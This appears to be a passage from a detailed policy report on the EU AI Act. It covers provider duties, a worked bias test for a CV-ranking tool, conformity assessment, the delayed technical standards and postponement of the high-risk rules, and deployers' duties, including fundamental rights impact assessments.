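Risk management continues for as long as the tool is in use. The company must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the ones it can't remove, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. These include a recruiter's habit of accepting the top five names without reading further, because Article 14 specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They probably don't include an employer's decision to ignore every woman on the shortlist.

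The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where employers will use the tool, so records from German engineering firms may be a poor basis for hiring nurses in Spain. To check for bias by ethnicity or disability, the company may need sensitive data that the GDPR normally forbids it to use. Article 4a allows this if no other data, including artificial data, would do. The company must restrict access to the data, not share them with anyone, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Employers and makers of other AI systems now have the same permission because bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a tool, according to Recital 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act.

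The company builds on another firm's language model, so it also needs a written agreement with that firm on the information and technical access it will receive. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The quality management system must cover 13 subjects, from design checks to staff responsibilities, in proportion to the company's size. The company keeps most of these documents for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

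Much of this work is paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four AI specialists classified. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority dealt directly with risks specific to AI. The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, which will itself have to comply with such rules. The count gives the duty to print the provider's contact details the same weight as the duty to use representative data, so it is a better guide to how the text is structured than to where companies will spend their time.

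### A bias test without a pass mark

Suppose the company tests its tool on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. Experienced recruiters have already judged which applicants were suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 300 (30%) | 210 (21%) |
| Suitable, according to the recruiters | 400 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants the tool rejected | 140 (35% of the suitable) | 120 (40% of the suitable) |
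| Unsuitable applicants the tool shortlisted | 40 (7% of the unsuitable) | 30 (4% of the unsuitable) |
| Applicants the tool judged correctly | 82% | 85% |

The tool is slightly more accurate overall for women than for men. But it shortlists women at only 70% of the rate for men, and American agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that anything below 80% was a warning sign. It also rejects a larger share of suitable women than of suitable men, although the five-point difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

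The company could shortlist another 90 women to make the selection rates equal. If 50 of them were suitable, the tool would then reject 23% of suitable women and 35% of suitable men. Making the selection rates equal creates this new gap because the recruiters judged more of the men suitable. Any bias in the recruiters' judgments would carry over into the test.

The Act doesn't specify which of these figures matters or how large a gap is too large. Article 9 requires the company to choose measures and thresholds that suit the tool's purpose before testing it. The tool passes if the company chose to allow a gap of up to five points in how often suitable applicants are rejected, but fails if it chose the 80% rule. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive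 multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy. Technical standards may narrow the company's choices.

Averages also hide what happens to individuals. A company that trains its model ten times, with small changes to the data or settings, may get ten models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If five of them would shortlist an applicant and five would reject her, her result depends on which model the company happens to use. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers measure this disagreement and tell employers about it, so that a recruiter can look at the doubtful cases. They argue that the Act already requires providers to report performance for specific persons. But Article 13 requires this for "specific persons or groups of persons" only "when appropriate", so a provider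 could reasonably answer that figures for groups are enough. The proposal is still sensible, since it mainly requires the provider to retrain its model several times.

### Two ways to assess a system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment by one of two procedures. Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. Under the other procedure, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation and issues a certificate. For systems on the Annex III list, the certificate lasts up to four years before the provider has to renew it.

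| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider chooses either procedure |
| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body |
| All other Annex III uses, including recruitment, credit and education | Internal control |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

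When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

Under Article 43(2), the CV tool goes through internal control, with no notified body involved. *Notification*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, wrongly states that a notified body must take part whenever a system is high-risk.

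For products, the assessment procedure depends on laws that legislators wrote without AI in mind. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures in all the Section A laws and finds that several of them include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management, although both of the Act's own procedures rely on one. The paper predates the 2026 amendment, which appears to close this gap by requiring that audit for high-risk AI in all Section A products.

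Their other finding, which still holds, is that medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment. Software made to order to guide treatment can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if a mistake could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, but anyone can verify this gap by reading the two laws.

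### How many notified bodies there are

A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, sell no consultancy on high-risk systems, and employ people who understand AI. It usually proves its competence through accreditation. A national authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the body is not accredited.

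In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. Accreditation alone doesn't allow a company to issue certificates, and it is unclear how many bodies have completed notification since then, though the number is probably small. Recital 2 of the 2026 amendment attributes part of the burden on companies to late national preparations, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors for medical AI.

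Parliament and the Council tried to speed this up. A body that already assesses several kinds of product now needs only one designation under the AI Act, and can make a single application where the product law provides for it. Existing product assessors must apply by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin, which leaves little time to deal with late applicants.

### Declaration, marking and registration

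The company then signs the declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it. It also adds the CE marking. For software, this can be a digital mark that users can easily reach through the interface. The company also registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

A Californian provider must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps copies of the main documents and answers the authorities' questions. The tool's importer must check that the provider has carried out the assessment, drawn up the documentation and added the marking, but these checks detect missing paperwork, not poor testing.

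### Monitoring and serious incidents

After the sale, the company must collect and review information about how the tool works in use. For example, an employer might notice that applicants who took parental leave rarely reach the top of the list. If the company has reason to think the tool breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and tell the employers who use it. If the fault endangers people's health, safety or rights, the company must also investigate the cause and inform the market surveillance authority.

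Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights also counts, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool would qualify. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

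These deadlines help only when somebody notices the incident, and employers rarely learn that a tool has ranked good applicants too low. If the tool runs on the employer's own computers, the provider may not have the logs. The most useful monitoring would therefore compare results across many employers, which requires their cooperation and a lawful way to share the data.

### When a customer becomes the provider

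Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies the system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that sells the CV tool under its own brand becomes the provider, though it and the original provider can agree by contract to divide the work differently.

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the tool's purpose. Changing only the colours on the screen would not count, but retraining the tool on an agency's own hiring records probably would, because the new data could change how the tool treats women or older applicants.

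When someone else turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original company stops being the provider of that version, but it must supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it clearly prohibited the change. An employer that ignores the maker's instructions and uses a general chatbot to rank CVs could therefore become responsible for a system that it didn't build and can't examine.

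The same definition applies when the company changes its own tool. If it replaces the language model and the rankings shift, it may have to repeat the conformity assessment. It can reduce this risk by describing such replacements in the first assessment, along with the tests each new model must pass.

### The criticism of self-assessment

Nobody outside the company has to examine the CV tool before employers start using it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that the EU chose not to have public authorities evaluate and authorise high-risk systems the way they do with medicines. Civil society organisations object that systems for most of the Annex III uses, which legislators listed because they can seriously affect people's lives, therefore reach the market with only their makers' assurance that they comply. Their concern applies to the bias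 test, where the same company selects the applications, the measure and the threshold, and earns money only if the tool passes. It can get the result it wants without cheating, by choosing the most favourable of several defensible measures.

Defenders of the Act reply that the company's verdict isn't final. Authorities can demand the documents, test the tool, order a recall and impose fines. These powers give a company a reason to test honestly, and it usually understands its own system better than a visiting assessor would.

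They can also point to the shortage of assessors. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found 142 start-ups with high-risk uses in its German sample alone, and a handful of notified bodies could not examine them all by December 2027. Outside assessment would not remove the conflict of interest either, because providers choose and pay their assessors.

The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to require outside assessment now, but that reason will weaken as more of them qualify. Parliament and the Council allowed for this by letting the Commission use delegated acts to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available. Biometrics, the only Annex III area with compulsory outside checks, may however have fewer of them once harmonised standards arrive, because a provider that fully applies those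 standards can avoid the notified body.

The argument that authorities can inspect a system later is strongest for faults that people can see. Rejected applicants rarely know how a recruitment tool ranked them, so few will complain, and an authority that waits for complaints will seldom inspect the company's file. Self-assessment is defensible for these tools only if authorities also test some of them without waiting for a complaint.

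### Product-safety methods and fundamental rights

Some legal scholars see a problem with the assessment method itself, whoever carries it out. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) say the Act combines two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if it doesn't account for the structural differences between the two. In another version of the article, they warn that the result could be "insufficient levels of both".

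The argument rests on three ideas from the study of law and technology. The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. The regulatory lens is the way legislators frame a technology. If they see AI as a product, they tend to notice the problems that product law can solve. Almada and Petit called this "a mismatch between means and ends" in an earlier version, *The EU AI act* (2023). Path dependence is the tendency of institutions to keep working as they were set up to, so authorities with long experience of lifts and toys may look for the kinds of fault they already know.

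The CV tool shows how product safety differs from the protection of fundamental rights. A lift manufacturer can estimate how often a door will injure someone and reduce that number until the remaining risk is acceptable, but an applicant whom the tool rejects because she is a woman has suffered discrimination, however rare such cases are. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) likewise describes Article 9's acceptance of a "residual risk" as the language of product safety and "not a bill of rights".

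Kaminski (2026) examines the effects of treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. Product rules focus on the tool and its test results, but a thoroughly tested tool can still be part of an unfair procedure. If legislators had started from the hiring process, for example, they might have asked first whether the recruiter must give reasons and whether the applicant can challenge them.

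Ahern observes that a risk management system is considerably harder to build when it must treat rights as equal in importance to safety. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists open questions about enforcement, including what part market surveillance authorities will play in identifying breaches of fundamental rights and how much weight will be given to assessments of a system's effect on those rights.

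Defenders of the Act can answer that it adds to rights law without replacing it. Applicants can still sue under discrimination law and rely on the GDPR, and the Act makes providers produce test results and logs that might otherwise not exist. This is a strong answer to the claim that product-safety methods are useless for protecting rights, but a weaker one to the worry that companies and authorities will treat a complete file as proof of fairness. A judge could find that selection rates of 30% for men and 21% for women amount to discrimination, even if the tool had passed every test its maker set.

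## Technical standards and the dispute over delaying the rules

The maker of the CV tool could choose its own measure and threshold for bias because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such words into requirements an assessor can check. The first one arrived in 2026, more than a year late, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules largely because the others weren't ready.

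### How a word becomes a test

A standard for the AI Act normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request listing the subjects it wants covered. It sent the first in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the adopted text.
2. Experts from the national standards bodies write a draft. They work in Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in June 2021.
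3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the finished text.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers.

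For the CV tool, a standard on accuracy could require the company to report how many suitable applicants it rejects, explain where its test applications came from, and set its threshold before it sees the results. An assessor could check all three. But the standard could hardly set a single pass mark, because JTC 21 is writing its main standards for every sector, and an error rate that is tolerable for sorting CVs might be too high for reading X-rays. The standard will probably prescribe how AI companies choose and defend a number, rather than give them a fixed measure like the toy makers' cylinder.

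The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing standards in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. These criteria are hard to satisfy all at once, because experts who set a maximum error rate would be interpreting the word "appropriate".

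### If the standards don't come

Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. The listed grounds include standards that deal poorly with fundamental rights. The Commission may do so only if it has cited no standard on the subject and expects none within a reasonable period.

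Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They put more pressure on companies than a standard does, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least as good.

CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, but in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It preferred standards that reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups, and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission could have relied less on JTC 21 by writing its own specifications, but it chose to wait. Writing them would also have taken time and much of the same expertise.

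### Where the standards stand

The 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for all the standards. By autumn 2026 the Commission had cited one of them.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted July 2026; cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry due August 2025, began May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
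| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry due February 2025, began May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

The dates for the two late drafts come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The risk management draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, providers have been able to rely on EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. This standard helps the CV company show that it has the procedures Article 17 requires, but gives no presumption that the tool is accurate or fair.

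The committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a factsheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The 18 include background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, none of which gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The delay arose partly because JTC 21 had to write standards for a law that was still changing and couldn't simply adopt existing ones. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, because it rests on a different idea of risk and has a different overall objective. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

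In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that let them publish a draft standard without a formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a disability organisation points out that a bias test ignores disabled applicants, companies may be using that test before anyone corrects it. The first standard seems to have had a formal vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists one that closed in June 2026.

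### Private bodies and questions of rights

Suppose JTC 21 has to decide whether a recruitment tool should shortlist men and women at similar rates or reject similar shares of suitable men and women. A tool can't always do both, as the CV company's figures showed. Choosing between them is a decision about fairness, and employees of companies that sell such tools may help make it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this problem with the 2021 draft, and civil society groups have kept raising it since.

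Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the minutes and working papers public.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who makes up JTC 21. The Observatory's research found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, but admits that it holds no official statistics. An "independent" could also be a consultant with corporate clients, and disclosing affiliations would settle this. CEN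 and CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent when they pass on what they have heard.

Influence is also hard to judge from the number of participants. Four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have a recognised role in European standardisation and receive EU funding for it. The consumer body ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for work on all standards, not only those for AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the organisation for small firms leads the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The environmental organisation mostly follows the work. The Commission's evaluation of the system found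 that long procedures, costs and a lack of specialist skills still hold such groups back. They can argue for changes to a draft, but only the national standards bodies can vote on it.

The Commission defends the system mainly by pointing to its control over the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and it can refuse to cite a bad standard. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard once it is cited, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission also argues that the work needs people who build AI, and that AI providers could not take part if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups.

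The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it does scrutinise standards. But its officials check a standard against the law and cannot rewrite the technical content. They can block a standard that omits bias altogether, but they have less basis to object when JTC 21 picks one of several defensible measures of bias, because all of them may be compatible with a legal term like "appropriate". Civil society's criticism is strongest for such choices.

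### Access to the standards

Standards bodies normally sell their standards to companies and depend on the income. Two rulings by the Court of Justice have made charging for standards harder to defend. In *James Elliott*, in 2016, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org*, in March 2024, it ruled that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards, mostly on toys, that two non-profit groups had requested.

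The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, which should now include EN 18286. It says the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or the names of experts, because these have no legal effect. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it gives the public a right to the text only after the experts have made their choices. The enquiry is therefore the main chance to influence those choices, and the emergency measures weaken it.

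The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of standards was meaningful. But she urged the Commission to use its available means to make those bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her suggestions don't bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

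Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law that the whole standardisation system is based on. Parliament and the Council could add disclosure duties to it.

### The campaign to stop the clock

By mid-2025 the standards were overdue, and the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, which were weeks away. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause.

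Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, called on 16 September for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. The Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws the same day. Several business groups asked for a new timetable, while non-governmental organisations and individual citizens disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized companies mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

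Civil society organisations and trade unions feared that changing the dates would lead to changes in the rules themselves. Shortly before the Commission published its plans, they called in a public letter for a halt to "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws. The proposal of 19 November 2025 gave them some reason to worry, because besides moving the dates it loosened the duties on registration and staff knowledge and widened the use of sensitive data.

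The Commission prepared no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. That is a weak reason to skip one when the proposal would postpone the Act's main protections by up to 16 months. The Commission had evidence of the delays in standards and national preparations, but it didn't describe in comparable detail how postponement would affect the people the rules protect.

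### A moving date or a fixed one

The Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that standards or other aids to compliance were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for products. Even without that confirmation, the rules would have started by 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and by 2 August 2028 for products.

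If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that enough material was ready, the CV company would have had to comply by 1 September. Until March, it couldn't have known whether to hire staff and book tests for that summer or for the winter. It might also have disputed whether a guidance document could adequately replace a missing standard.

Those with a stake in the law wanted different things.

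| Group | Start of the high-risk rules | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Six more months for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
| Connect Europe and GSMA (telecoms) | One year after the standards are in place | Lighter duties on registration and staff knowledge |
| SMEunited (small firms) | Tied to standards and official guidance | Practical guidance from the Commission |
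| European Digital SME Alliance | Called the proposal "a step forward" | Preference for European suppliers in public purchasing |
| BEUC (consumers) | Worried by the delay | Keep registration and staff-knowledge duties; no wider use of sensitive data |
| European data protection authorities | Supported the general aim of easing implementation | Strict limits on sensitive data; keep registration and staff-knowledge duties |

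One weakness of the telecoms groups' plan was that the rules could start only a year after the standards were ready. Every month of delay in JTC 21 would have postponed the rules by another month, and some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that would benefit from a postponement. The Commission's final dates would have limited this problem but not removed the uncertainty.

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and chose fixed dates. Parliament's two lead committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The institutions therefore agreed on the timetable before they began to negotiate. Both approved the final law in June, and in recital 40 they stress legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays.

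Legislators adopted the latest dates in the Commission's own proposal, which were also the dates CCIA Europe had asked for. Critics of the big technology companies may see this as a victory for lobbying, but a company that must comply on a known day has less to gain from slow standards. Fixed dates were probably the better choice for companies and the public once legislators had decided to delay the rules.

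They may also have mattered less in practice than the argument suggested. The Commission took about three months to review and cite EN 18286. If JTC 21 publishes the logging standard at the end of May 2027 as planned, and its review takes as long, providers could rely on it from about September. Six months after that would be March 2028, so if the Commission had waited for this standard, the final date of 2 December 2027 would have come first.

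Under the fixed dates, the CV company would have only about three months to adapt its logs to the cited text. It can work from the draft before then, but the text may change. If the standard is delayed again, the duty to keep logs will still take effect unless legislators postpone the rules a second time. In recital 40, they told the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but they set no consequence if it fails to do so.

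### Was the delay justified?

The companies' best argument concerned both uniformity and cost. Without a harmonised standard, a provider must guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in Spain and Poland may interpret it differently. The Act exists largely to prevent such differences. Large companies can hire lawyers and engineers to defend their guesses, but a start-up may have to copy another company's or wait for the standard.

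Until standards or common specifications exist, makers of biometric systems must also find one of the few notified bodies. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought the longer timetable was reasonable. The Commission expected the delay to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

The delay, however, leaves the people whom the systems assess without the Act's high-risk protections for 16 more months. A CV tool that ranks 10,000 applicants a month would assess 160,000 people in that time. If they sue for discrimination, they may lack the test results and logs that the Act would have required. Companies had also known the requirements since 2024. Some could have prepared earlier, and those that did gained little when the date moved.

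There is a good case for delaying requirements that depend on measurement, such as accuracy, robustness and data quality, but a much weaker one for delaying the rest. A company doesn't need a European standard to enter its name and product in a public database, and an employer doesn't need one to tell workers that it uses a high-risk system. Parliament and the Council could have kept the original date for duties like these, but they postponed the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers together. A single date is simpler, but it delayed information that would have helped people and authorities find problems in the meantime.

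### Systems already on sale

For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months, because Article 111 exempts systems already on sale until their design changes significantly. Legislators moved the cut-off for this exemption when they moved the start of the rules, so every system that companies launch between August 2026 and December 2027 can now qualify.

In recital 39 of the amendment, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union also clarify that the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. A company that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards without extra certification. For example, if a manufacturer sells its first AI-controlled lift door in July 2028, it can still sell the same model in 2033 without ever having met the Act's high-risk requirements, while a competitor's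 new model must meet all of them.

There are sensible reasons to exempt old systems, but an exemption with no end date for private customers goes further than those reasons require. Product laws rarely force manufacturers to redesign everything they already sell, and the documents the Act requires, such as records of where the training data came from, can be hard to reconstruct years later. The bans in Article 5 still apply to old systems. A deadline like the 2030 one for public authorities' systems would have given companies time to adapt and given applicants and patients a date from which they could expect protection.

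Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which depends partly on whether the change was planned for in the first conformity assessment. An exempt system has never had such an assessment, so the definition fits it badly. Market surveillance authorities could reasonably treat any change that affects accuracy or bias as significant.

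That reading would protect people better, but it could also discourage repairs. If the CV company discovers that its exempt tool ranks mothers too low, retraining the model might trigger all the high-risk duties, while leaving the fault alone would not. Discrimination law still gives the company a reason to act if somebody finds out. The exemption will probably last longest for equipment such as medical scanners, which manufacturers may sell with the same software for many years.

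## Duties of organisations that use AI, and the rights of people affected

An employer using a well-tested CV tool can still treat applicants badly if it gives the tool the wrong job description or accepts every ranking without reading further. Article 26 therefore gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. For recruitment, these duties begin on 2 December 2027.

### An employer's duties

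Suppose a supermarket chain that receives 5,000 applications a year buys the version of the tool that ranks applicants. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the chain must follow the provider's instructions for using the tool. If the provider warns in its instructions that the tool reads Polish CVs badly, the chain needs another way to assess the people who send them.

The chain must also assign oversight of the tool to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trained recruiter doesn't have enough authority if only a manager can change the shortlist, or enough support if they have to check 300 CVs in one morning.

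Before the chain starts using the tool at work, it must tell workers' representatives and the staff whom the tool will affect, such as employees who apply for promotion. Outside applicants have a right to know under a separate rule, which requires deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 26 sets no time for this notice, but it would help applicants more in the job advertisement than in a rejection email.

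Once the tool is running, the chain must make sure that any input data it controls, such as the job descriptions and CVs it uploads, are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty does not cover the data the provider used to train the tool. The chain must also monitor the tool and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If applicants notice a pattern only a year later, the chain may already have deleted the logs.

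Suppose a recruiter sees that none of the 240 applicants over 55 got an interview in the past three months, while one in eight younger applicants did. At the same rate, 30 of the older applicants would have had one. The chain has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights, so it must suspend its use of the tool and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, such as unlawful discrimination, it must tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must make the provider's incident report itself.

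None of this happens unless someone checks the tool's results for bias. Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data for this purpose but expressly does not require them to check. An employer that never compares results for older and younger applicants may never have a reason to suspend the tool, and it has little incentive to compare them because it could find evidence against itself. The provider could reduce this problem by including regular bias checks in its instructions, which the employer would then have to follow.

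Some employers will have none of these duties. Article 111 exempts "operators" of systems already on sale, and that term includes deployers. If the chain uses a tool that was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly since, the exemption appears to cover the chain as well as the provider.

Article 26 sets special rules for some deployers. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system and may not use one that its provider has failed to register. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Police need approval from a court or a similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours, to use facial recognition on recorded footage to look for a suspect. They do not need approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. Every search must be linked to a crime,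 a threat or a missing person, and police must report their use of these systems every year.

### Training for everyone else

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk level of its systems. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and to recognise the harm it can do. Until July 2026, organisations had to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee any individual's level.

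Suppose the supermarket gives its buyers a low-risk AI office assistant that sometimes invents suppliers' delivery terms. Under the old wording, an authority could ask whether the buyers knew enough to check those terms. It can now ask only whether the supermarket took suitable steps to teach them, so a short course may be enough even if some buyers learned little from it.

Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, accurately describes the AI literacy requirements as "softened", but the Commission had wanted to go further. Its November 2025 proposal would have removed companies' duty and told governments to encourage training instead. The final text keeps the duty and adds support. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, must adopt recommendations. Member states compared their experience of AI literacy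 at the Board's meeting on 18 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

For high-risk systems the softening matters less, because Article 26 still requires the people who oversee them to be competent and trained.

### Who must assess the effect on rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for any use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score individuals' credit or to price life and health insurance.

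The supermarket therefore doesn't have to assess its CV tool under Article 27, but a city council that buys the same tool does. A biased ranking can harm an applicant as much at the supermarket as at the council. Legislators could defend the distinction on the grounds that public bodies have direct duties to respect fundamental rights and often provide things people can't get elsewhere. Private employers will also often have to assess the tool under data protection law.

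The deployer must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, using a template from the AI Office. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change.

The AI Office published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27, and an accompanying notice explains who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on their own systems, and it plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

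In April 2025, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) called for public consultation on the template, guidance to go with it, and assessors who know human rights law or have help from someone who does. The Commission has acted on the first two requests. The third matters because a deployer's own staff may complete every part of the template without recognising a rights problem.

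### A benefits office works through the questions

FRA has found that AI can profoundly affect people's rights when authorities use it to decide who receives public benefits (foreword to FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI*, 2025). Suppose a city's benefits office wants software that flags housing benefit claims that may be invalid, so that caseworkers can check them before paying. The office receives 12,000 claims a year. In a trial on last year's claims, the software flagged 600, of which 150 were invalid. The other 450 claimants would have waited three extra weeks for money they were entitled to.

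| What Article 27 requires | The office's answer |
|---|---|
| The process | The software flags claims, and a caseworker checks each flagged claim before payment |
| Period and frequency | Every new claim, for two years |
| People affected | 12,000 claimants a year and their families, especially people with irregular earnings |
| Specific risks | Valid claims are delayed and tenants fall behind with rent |
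| Human oversight | The caseworker sees why the software flagged a claim and can clear it at once |
| Measures if the risks occur | An advance payment after seven days, a complaints officer, and a manager who can switch the software off |

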